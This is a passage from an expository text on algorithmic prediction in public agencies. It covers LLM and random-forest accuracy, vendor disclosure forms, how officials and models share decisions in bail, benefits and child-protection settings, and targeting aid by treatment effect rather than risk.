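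Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, predicted which of four housing levels each of 471 clients of a street outreach charity would reach.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama models without training on these clients | 23–33% |
| The same models with summaries of caseworkers' notes | 31–47% |
| Smaller Llama model told which recorded fact predicts best | 62% |
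| Random forest | 61% |
| Larger Llama model trained on these clients | 70% |

The notes helped the untrained models, but one sentence pointing out the most predictive fact, the client's best earlier housing placement, helped more and brought the smaller model level with the forest. The trained model's nine-point lead over the forest is uncertain because it amounts to about six people in a planned test set of only about 70 clients. Adding the notes to the trained model left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 69%, and narrowed the average differences in its performance between groups.

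General knowledge can also mislead. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to the facts already on record. Earlier offences often predict later ones, but not in that group of defendants. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and two other models on Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants. The models were no more accurate than lay people or COMPAS and predicted too many new crimes. Their accuracy changed when the researchers attached a photograph of an unrelated person.

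An agency with past records would do better to ask a language model to write the code for a short rule, which officials can read and test, than to have it judge applicants one by one. The prompt should explain how officials will use the forecasts and how past decisions affected the records. Zhang and Coston found that without this guidance, even the newest models often write predictive code that estimates the wrong target.

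### What to demand from a vendor

Most agencies buy their systems, and a vendor rarely has reason to publish a comparison that its product might lose. More than 600 American public bodies belong to the GovAI Coalition, which asks vendors to complete a FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them.

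Twenty-one of the 39 forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a figure. Other forms gave figures that no reader could interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported tests used public data. Twenty-two forms received the lowest of three scores on training data. Vendors described the purpose of their products much better.

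The interviews help to explain this. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising, and it reviews them mainly for completeness. Some agencies rely instead on security certificates, which do not cover a model's accuracy. The counts include chatbots and permit software as well as predictive models, and they don't measure what a determined buyer could obtain, since a vendor may reveal more in private. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest using the form to start a conversation, then running tests, including some by outsiders.

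A buyer of a predictive model could ask for the following before signing:

- The number of cases the model would flag in a normal month, how many of those flags would be right and how many true cases it would miss, at the threshold the agency would use.
- The results of present practice and of a rule with two or three facts on the same cases, which should come from the agency's own recent records.
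- The time at which each input enters the record, and the model's accuracy when it uses only what was there before any official had acted.
- The population, period and outcome on which the vendor trained the model, and the name of every customer that has tested it independently.
- For a language model, the results of running the same cases again with the applicants in a different order.
- A period in shadow mode on new cases, with most of the payment due only if the model then beats the simple rule by an agreed margin.

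A vendor may say it can't supply the second item because no earlier customer recorded how well its officials were doing. The agency can produce those figures itself by having officials judge a few hundred new cases before the outcomes are known. It should start before inviting bids.

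## Dividing the decision between the official and the model

Once the benefits office has compared its officials with the vendor's model on the same claims, it knows which chooses better alone. Most agencies still use both. They show an official the model's forecast and let her decide, hoping she will follow the good forecasts and correct the bad ones. In many experiments, people with a model have done worse than the model alone, although the combination has worked well in a few real agencies.

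### Five ways to share the work

| Arrangement | How it would work in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Advice | An official sees the score and decides freely which claims to inspect. |
| Default with override | The office inspects every claim the model flags unless an official records a reason not to. |
| Second reader | The official and the model judge each claim separately, and a colleague settles disagreements. |
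| Referral of uncertain cases | The model decides claims with very high or very low scores, and an official decides the rest. |
| Full automation | The model decides every claim, and an official looks at one only if the claimant complains. |

Agencies often combine these arrangements. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, for example, the AI system both advised the radiologists and determined how many of them read each image.

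Referring doubtful cases to an official can help even if she is less accurate than the model overall. Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases: 630 of the 700 with clear scores and 170 of the 300 with doubtful ones. If the official is right in 65% of the doubtful cases, she gets 195 right and the total rises to 825. She also reads 300 files instead of 1,000. But cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If she were right in only half of the doubtful cases, the total would drop to 780.

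### When informed overrides do harm

An official overrides a model when she departs from its recommendation. Suppose the same model gives a yes-or-no answer in all 1,000 cases, and an official reverses 200 of them. She spots its mistakes somewhat better than chance, since the model was wrong in 30% of the cases she picked, compared with 20% overall. She corrects 60 errors but turns 140 right answers into wrong ones. That leaves 720 right decisions, 80 fewer than if she had reversed none.

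In general, if she reverses n answers and the model was wrong in a share q of them, the number of right decisions changes by

n × q − n × (1 − q) = n × (2q − 1)

This is positive only if q is above 50%, so she has to find cases in which the model is more likely to be wrong than right. Cases in which the model is wrong more often than usual are much easier to find, and they are the ones that make an official feel she should step in.

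The same official could improve the results by overriding the model less often. Suppose that in 40 of her 200 reversals she knew something specific, such as that an employer had sent the office the wrong wage, and the model was wrong in 28 of those cases. In the other 160 she only felt that something was odd, and the model was wrong in 32. If she reversed only the first 40, she would correct 28 errors and introduce 12, and 816 decisions would be right.

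The break-even point changes if one kind of error costs more than the other. A reversal is worthwhile on average if q is above

loss if the model was right / (loss if the model was right + gain if the model was wrong)

In the benefits office, an official who adds an inspection that the model did not recommend gains $500 if the model is wrong and loses $100 if it is right, so she breaks even when the chance that the model is wrong is one in six. If she cancels a recommended inspection, she gains $100 if the model is wrong and loses $500 if it is right, so the break-even chance is five in six. An office with these costs could let officials add inspections freely but require a strong reason for cancelling one. If the office also counts the harm to claimants and puts the cost of a needless inspection at $1,000, the break-even chance rises to two-thirds for adding an inspection and falls to one-third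 for cancelling one.

### Laboratory experiments with AI advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare results across tasks. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

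The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI system did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 on average where people were better, but adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 where the AI system was better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system's advice.

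An experiment on difficult sepsis cases fits this pattern. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical-care doctors to choose treatments for written cases that five experts had already assessed. The table compares results for the doctors who saw a single recommended treatment with results for two tasks from an earlier experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. It shows the percentage of correct answers or, for sepsis, of best treatments.

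| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Treating complex sepsis | 47% | 32% | 56% |

The sepsis doctors did much better than if they had always followed the AI system, but their lead over unaided doctors could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one but better. Recording only whether they accepted or rejected the advice would have missed this. In the records of 6,928 earlier patients, the same system's choices had been associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' choices, except in several groups of complex cases. A hospital could therefore have good reason to use the system for routine cases and refer complex ones to doctors.

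Newer AI systems have not changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI system alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but other features of those experiments may explain this. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the exact figures may contain errors.

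Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis told participants the right answer after each case. Where participants got explanations of the AI's output but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback they did 0.30 better, though this estimate rests on 24 results and its range of uncertainty includes zero. No experiment had randomly varied whether participants got feedback, so feedback is promising but unproven.

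Experts can also misuse good advice. In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses. The predictions did not help on average, although they were more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same image and the same shadow could cause errors in both. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it's usually better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist using AI.

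The order of work may also matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI output alongside their own assessment than when the case passed from clinician to AI or from AI to clinician.

### A bail judge with and without a score

Participants in laboratory studies don't face a defendant or press coverage. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of a modern risk score in a real court. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the Public Safety Assessment in randomly selected cases. This tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation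 for either cash bail or release on a signature, without a deposit.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. They first had to deal with the problem of selective labels, since nobody can observe how a defendant on cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Random assignment solves part of this problem.

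For example, suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two equal groups. In the first group, the judge doesn't see the score and releases 750 people on a signature, of whom 600 behave well and 150 don't. In the second, the judge sees the score and also releases 750, of whom 620 behave well and 130 don't. On average, the two groups contain the same number of people who would behave well after such a release. The judge must therefore have imposed needless cash bail on 20 fewer people in the second group, and released 20 fewer who misbehaved. This gives the difference in errors between the groups, even though the total in each is unknown. The reasoning assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

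In the trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75% when the judge had. The share of defendants who got cash bail hardly changed (25.2% and 25.6%). Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors. They also estimated that following the recommendation in every case would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

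That last comparison is weaker evidence of the judge's skill than it seems. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, but only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent crime. Even if the score ranked everyone perfectly, a rule that strict would impose cash bail on people who would not have committed such a crime, and they would make up roughly 31% of all defendants. A more lenient cut-off might have changed the result. The trial also used interim data and involved only one judge, and other judges might use the score better or worse.

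### College applications with two equally good scores

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether a score influences the people who see it. They trained two models on slightly different years of past applications to predict admission to a selective American university. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

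Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, about 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher one and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. So although the Rashomon effect makes an arbitrary choice between equally good models unavoidable, that choice need not determine what happens to a person if an officer makes the decision.

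The scores may have had more influence than the result first suggests, because the trial can't exclude an effect of about one percentage point, which would raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers mostly ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. If officers ignored them, the university was protected from the scores' faults but also got no benefit from the scores.

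### Overrides in sentencing and bail

Most evidence on courts comes from changes in policy and from differences between judges, which leave more room for other explanations than a randomised trial does. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found none of the improvement in public safety that the designers had expected. Judges used the scores less over time and continued to be lenient with young defendants, whose scores were often high.

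Many judges think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same act, and the score doesn't measure blame. Their leniency toward young defendants would look like a series of bad overrides if the only aim of sentencing were to prevent crime. The calculation with q counts errors in predicting one outcome, so it can't show whether an override was wrong when the official also had another legitimate aim.

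Some overrides are harder to defend. A reform in Kentucky used risk scores to set a default bail recommendation. Alex Albright (2019) found that judges overrode it with harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. The judges' discretion therefore widened the racial gap in detention. In later work, Albright found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases, and suggested that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. An official may therefore follow a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

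Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Those judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking but uninformative facts. The average official's performance may therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular official should have discretion.

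### Child protection in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child-welfare score is the best-known case in which staff improved on a model. The score is usually advice to the hotline staff who decide which reports to investigate. For some high-risk families, however, investigation is the default, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look at the family's records.

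Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under the staff's decisions and would have been 20 under the tool's. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the staff's decisions were better for children, because the comparison didn't measure whether investigations reached those in danger. The comparison also provides little evidence on whether the county did better with the tool than without it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites two studies that compared decisions before and after such tools were introduced. Both found smaller racial gaps with the tool, but less clear effects on children's welfare.

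The two sets of results are compatible. Staff who see the score may produce a smaller gap than either staff without it or the tool alone, if staff and the tool each correct some of the other's errors.

### Two randomised trials in child protection

Stronger evidence comes from a Colorado county that used a similar score from the same developers. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned 4,681 reported children, by household, to two groups. The teams of social workers deciding whom to investigate could see the score for one group but had only the usual records for the other. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020.

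The score summarised a family's past contact with child protection and forecast whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. It did not take the new allegation into account. In training, the developers used this gap to teach social workers when to depart from the score. The agency must investigate a clear report of sexual abuse even if the child has a low score because there is no history. If the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect, the agency should not investigate, even when a long history gives the child a high score.

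Children in the group with scores had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, a difference of six percentage points. The agency investigated about the same share of families in both groups, and the improvement didn't come from investigating more of the high-scoring children. Notes from the meetings suggest that social workers who had the score spent less effort piecing together a family's history and focused more on the new allegation, the other children in the home and who had custody.

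The trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how such a group would have done. In their January 2025 version, teams with the score compared favourably with even a best-case estimate for the algorithm, but the estimates were imprecise. In the abstract of their August revision, they claim more firmly that the teams did better. The main health results come from children reported in the first year, a restriction they hadn't planned, though they report similar results for the full sample. The findings on race are less certain because only 3.6% of the children, or about 170, were recorded as Black, and race was not recorded for 29%.

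A second trial also suggests that giving officials a risk score can benefit children. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors had a risk score for only some of them. Access to the score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial gaps. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital records, partly because moving a child to a foster home may change who notices and reports maltreatment. The score also helped in a different way than it did in Colorado, where high-scoring children received no more investigations or services than before.

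A likely reason the scores helped here but not in Dane County is that they saved scarce time. The Colorado teams had only minutes to decide on each family, whose records could go back years. The Dane County score used a few facts about a defendant's age and record, which a judge could take in without the score.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when available information shows it to be wrong. In the sepsis experiment, one group of doctors showed this bias when given a list of treatments to avoid. When the list wrongly included good treatments, these doctors chose a listed treatment in 4% of cases, compared with 16% for doctors without the list. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

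Some people make the opposite error and stop using a forecast after they see it make a mistake, even if it still does better than they do. In hospitals, too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. An agency can't assume that its officials will make only one of these errors, or that they will behave the same way in the second year as in the first week.

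Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose measuring the changes separately. The next table gives made-up percentages of correct decisions for an office that tests its officials after a year.

| | Score available today | No score today |
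|---|---|---|
| Officials new to the score | 76% | 70% |
| Officials who have used it for a year | 72% | 64% |

The immediate effect is the gain when officials first see a score, here 76 − 70 = 6 points. Habituation is the change that comes with long use, here 72 − 76 = −4 points, perhaps because officials have stopped checking. Adding the two gives the overall effect of introducing the score, 72 − 70 = 2 points. The fourth measure compares the two groups on a day without the score, and the difference of 64 − 70 = −6 points is a loss of skill.

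Many trials would miss this loss. If an office gives its experienced officials the score for a random half of their cases, it will compare 72% with 64% and report a gain of 8 points. But decisions made with the score are only 2 points better than if the office had never introduced it. The other 6 points arise because the officials have become worse at deciding without it. This could affect trials like the one in Dane County, where the same judge decided cases with and without the score. The researchers looked for such an effect and found none, but they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

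Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning officials, rather than cases, to different schedules. Some officials always have the score, some never do, and others gain or lose it on different dates. An agency with only ten officials will get imprecise results from such a trial, but it can still withdraw the score for a week each year and check how its officials do without it.

Evidence that professionals lose skill when they use AI is still limited. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

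Loss of skill matters most where the official is supposed to catch the model's errors. In the first years, officials who learned the work without a score can notice when the score is wrong. Their successors will have learned with the score in front of them, and may not be able to recognise a doubtful claim without it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested to him that officials often can't tell a model's good forecasts from its bad ones, and that their overrides can add errors and bias. In his view, the policies then do harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who approved the decision,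 even though the official had no realistic way of catching the mistake.

In experiments, Green and Yiling Chen also found that risk scores can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other aims, even as the scores improve people's predictions. Counting prediction errors would not reveal this change. For example, a judge who sees a risk score may start to treat every case as mainly a question of risk, although liberty also matters under the law.

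Officials sometimes do provide the oversight that such rules assume. Staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores, and child injuries dropped when social workers in Colorado had a score. These cases refute a general claim that people can't oversee models, but they don't show that a rule requiring oversight will work in an office where nobody has tested it. Green's argument is strongest for tools like the Dane County score, where the official has little information that the model lacks and seldom learns whether an override was right. It is weaker where officials hear from the people involved and can check what they are told.

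A second reply is that people should make these decisions even if they don't improve accuracy, because their involvement matters for other reasons. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) observe that a person who is less accurate than an AI system can improve by always following it. They ask why anyone should then be involved, apart from ethical and legal considerations. Those considerations matter a great deal in public decisions, since a claimant may want someone to hear her and take responsibility for the answer. But an official who has 90 seconds per file and approves whatever the screen recommends doesn't provide that either. This reply therefore supports giving officials real power over decisions, and Green complains that many oversight rules only appear to give it.

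A third reply is that without an oversight rule, agencies might use the same tools with no human check. In response, Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case. This would take time and money that small agencies would find hard to spare. It is still a better rule than requiring a human in the process, because an agency can meet that requirement without improving any decisions.

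### When a person adds value

The conditions under which an official adds value follow from the override calculation. Suppose she reviews N cases at a cost of c each and reverses n of them, with the model wrong in a share q of those n. If each extra right decision is worth v, her review gains

n × (2q − 1) × v − N × c

In the earlier example, the official who reversed only 40 answers added 16 right decisions. If each is worth $500, that is $8,000. But if she read all 1,000 files at $15 each, her time cost $15,000, and the office would have done better to use the model alone. If the office could send her only the 300 doubtful cases, and these included the 40, the review would cost $4,500 and leave a gain of $3,500.

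For q to exceed one half, she usually needs information that the model lacks. Looking again at the same fields is unlikely to be enough, because the model has already combined them consistently. Kara Schechtman and colleagues (2025) estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions in Georgia State University's advising programme plausibly drew on knowledge from outside the algorithm. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, which the model lacked. If officials keep learning the same kind of fact, however, it should become a field in the model, like tenants' savings in the housing office.

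The official also needs time to find and use this information. An agency that introduces a model to cut staff may leave officials no time to telephone the employer or read the letter at the back of the file. The remaining overrides will then mostly be based on a feeling about the score. In the formula, a larger budget per case raises c but can also raise q, and an office has to test which effect is larger.

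An official needs feedback to learn which of her reasons are good. The benefits office could inspect a random sample of the claims on which officials and the model disagreed, whatever the final decision was, and tell each official the results. This is much easier for claims than for bail, because of selective labels.

Finally, she needs the authority to depart from the model. If every override requires a long form and a supervisor's signature, n will be close to zero and the review will use resources without improving decisions. An official who is criticised for bad overrides but not for following bad recommendations has a similar reason never to override the model. Some restriction on overrides is still useful. A rule requiring her to name the fact that the model lacks would probably have stopped many of the 160 harmful reversals in the example while allowing the 40 good ones.

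An office should be slow to decide which officials deserve this authority. If one of them makes 20 reversals and is right in 12, her rate of 60% has a standard error of 11 points, so luck could easily explain it. The office can learn more by pooling reversals from all its officials and sorting them by the reason given. If the model was wrong in 130 of 200 reversals based on a document it could not read, but in only 60 of 200 based on the claimant's manner on the phone, the office would have good evidence for allowing the first kind and stopping the second.

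## Choosing whom to help: risk of harm against effect of the intervention

Even if officials and a model together forecast almost perfectly which tenants will lose their homes, the housing office can still spend its money badly, because the households in most danger are not always the ones that a rent payment can keep in their homes. Suppose the office can now afford only 1,000 payments for its three groups of 1,000 households.

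| Group | Lose home without help | Lose home with help | Share of losses prevented | Homes saved by 1,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long arrears | 60% | 55% | 8% | 50 |
| B: recent job loss | 30% | 10% | 67% | 200 |
| C: recent separation | 20% | 15% | 25% | 50 |

If the office pays rent for group A, which is at highest risk, it saves 50 homes. If it helps group B, it saves 200. Choosing at random from all 3,000 households would save about 100, so choosing by risk saves fewer homes here than choosing at random. A more accurate risk model would save even fewer, because more of the payments would go to A.

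The effect of a payment is the risk without help multiplied by the share of losses that help prevents. This is 5 percentage points for A (60% × 1/12) and 20 for B (30% × 2/3). If payments prevented the same share of losses in every group, ranking by risk and ranking by effect would give the same order. An office that ranks by risk is relying on a hypothesis about those shares, usually without writing it down. A caseworker might be able to explain why the hypothesis fails. Tenants with long arrears may owe far more than the payment covers, while someone who has just lost a job may need only two months' rent.

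### Estimating effects with a lottery

Nobody can observe the treatment effect for a single household, which either gets the payment or doesn't. The office can estimate the average effect for a kind of household. X (the recorded facts), T (1 if the office helps) and Y(0) (the outcome without help) keep their earlier meanings. Y(1) is the outcome with help, and an outcome is 1 if the household keeps its home. The treatment effect for households with the facts x is

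τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

In a lottery, caseworkers' unrecorded knowledge can't influence T, so

τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

Suppose the office draws 500 winners and 500 losers from each group. In B, 450 winners and 350 losers keep their homes, so the estimated effect is 20 points, with a standard error of 2.4. In A, 225 winners and 200 losers keep theirs, so the estimated effect is 5 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The office can't rule out that payments do nothing for A, but it can still choose between the groups, because the gap of 15 points is nearly four times its own standard error.

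Estimates for smaller groups are much less precise. If the analyst splits B into ten equal kinds of household by family size and debt, each kind has only 50 winners and 50 losers, and the standard error rises to 7.7 points. Even if the true effect is 20 points for all ten, the largest estimate will typically be about 32 and the smallest about 8. Restoring the original precision for every kind would take ten times as many households.

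Even if an analyst splits a trial only once, into two halves, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference half as large as the overall effect therefore takes 16 times as many households as detecting the overall effect. This gives the office another reason to name its groups before the lottery, and to name only a few.

### Reminders to students

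Firms often direct retention programmes at the customers most likely to leave. In a 2018 study of one such programme, Eva Ascarza found that choosing customers by their predicted risk of leaving worked considerably worse than choosing them by the programme's estimated effect on them. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), Athey, Keleher and Spiess cite her result and report a similar one from public education.

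Students at the City University of New York have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, experimenters sent extra texts and emails to randomly chosen community-college students who had not renewed by February. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in the first year and from 38% to 50% in the second.

Athey and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the university could have reminded only some of the students. Choosing those least likely to apply did very poorly, choosing those most likely to apply did well, and starting with students in the middle did best.

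Their most successful method was fairly simple. It used the students who got no extra reminders to predict each student's chance of applying without one, then assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. A factor of 1.3 raises a 37% chance to about 43% and a 50% chance to 56.5%, but it raises a 5% chance to only 6.4% and a 95% chance to 96.1%. Under this assumption, reminders have the largest effect on students whose chance of applying without one is close to 50%.

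This method substantially outperformed a causal forest, which estimates how the effect varies across all the recorded facts. The forest's estimates for narrow groups were too noisy, as expected from the calculation for group B. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that their simple method would do badly if effects didn't follow the assumed pattern. An agency would need to test the rule of starting in the middle before adopting it, because a text message can prompt a student who already meant to apply, but help with rent may follow a different pattern.

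### Cash for the poorest or for those who gain most

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) uses a randomised trial of cash grants in rural Kenya to compare the two ways of choosing whom to help. The grants came from GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded. The researchers had registered a plan for the comparison in *GE Effects of Cash Transfers* (2017).

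Researchers predicted how much each of 4,749 eligible households would consume without a grant and how much a grant would add. The half predicted to be poorest consumed 45% less per person than the half predicted to gain most. But the grant raised consumption by 64% more in the half predicted to gain most than in the poorest half. Households with middle-aged heads were more likely to gain a lot, and those with young or old heads were more likely to be poor.

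A smaller gain can be worth more if it goes to someone poorer. Haushofer and colleagues therefore gave more weight to poorer households' gains and calculated whom a planner would choose. Across the range of weights they consider conventional, the planner chose at least as many households from the half that gained most as from the poorest half. In the published version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), they conclude that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

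All these households had already passed a simple poverty test, so the result applies only to choosing among poor people. It also depended on the outcome measured. The poorest households seemed to gain more on a planned index of food security, although the researchers attribute this to the way the index treats large households. An analyst who used ordinary regression would have wrongly predicted large gains for many of the poorest households, and might have concluded that the two aims conflicted little.

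### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Since 2012 Wisconsin has forecast each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the forecasts for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate and fewer than 70% of those labelled high. The AUC was 0.80, so the system ranked pupils well by risk.

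Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity to test whether the labels helped anyone. The state assigns the labels by a cut-off, so pupils just above and just below it have almost the same forecast but different labels. If the high-risk label brings useful help, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off.

The estimated jump from moderate to high risk was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. From low to moderate it was 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7. These results are consistent with no benefit and with quite a large one. They also apply only to pupils near the cut-offs, so they don't measure the system's effect on pupils at the greatest risk of dropping out.

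Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to turn a warning into useful help. They also describe a randomised trial of early warnings in 73 schools in other parts of the Midwest. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in schools with the warnings, but the warnings had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

They also question whether Wisconsin needs forecasts for individuals. Five schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and within a school a pupil's own record adds little to the forecast. The state could therefore direct help using only facts about schools and districts, which Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news outlet, would be much easier to act on. The argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. This is also a claim about treatment effects, and Wisconsin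 had no trial that could test it.

### Advisers at Georgia State

The advising scheme at Georgia State University, part of a randomised trial at 11 American universities, combined early warnings with advisers who had time to act on them. Students who came from low-income families or whose parents had not completed college got a dedicated adviser, a degree plan that the adviser reviewed regularly, and outreach after alerts of possible trouble. Most advisers had 150 students or fewer, far below the usual number.

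*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports the results after six years. At Georgia State, 68% of students in the advising scheme graduated, compared with 61% of the others (964 students, p = 0.018). Across all 11 universities, 70% of students in each group graduated.

One success among 11 universities calls for the same caution as the housing office's Northside result. If the scheme had no effect anywhere, the chance that at least one university would have a p-value of 0.018 or lower is about 18%. But chance is not the only possible explanation, because Georgia State led the project and ran the scheme for all six years, while the other ten universities stopped after three. The trial is reasonable evidence that sustained advising can work, but another university can't count on the same gain.

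The gain at Georgia State came almost entirely from Black students, whose graduation rate was 55% without the scheme and 70% with it. Among other students, the rate was 68% without it and 69% with it. Although neither the design nor the alerts used race, Rossman and colleagues found that Black students received more of the advising. They may have gained more because they got more help, rather than because the same help worked better for them. An analyst who saw only the two effects couldn't tell which explanation was right.

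The trial tested only the scheme as a whole. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for the advisers' own contribution using the advisers' logs, which cover about ten meetings per student over four years. They paired students with similar administrative records and, in the data, swapped the help that the two had received. If advisers had acted only on these records, the swaps should not have changed how well the help predicted grades or re-enrolment.

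For five of the 20 kinds of help, the real pattern predicted outcomes better than the swapped ones. Those five kinds made up 67% of the advisers' interventions, which is why an estimated two-thirds of interventions plausibly used outside knowledge. That estimate counts every intervention of those five kinds, and other causes can produce the same result. For instance, a student who asks for help with next term's timetable probably already plans to come back.

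The advisers' notes make the estimate more believable. One student needed courses close together because a health condition made walking difficult. Another had no permanent place to live. A student who felt unready for a maths course wanted to withdraw and take it in the summer, and the adviser agreed. A different student wanted a break from maths but needed the credits, so the adviser urged them to take it. A risk score could have put both maths students on the adviser's list, but it couldn't have shown that they needed opposite advice.

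### Recommending a programme for each jobseeker

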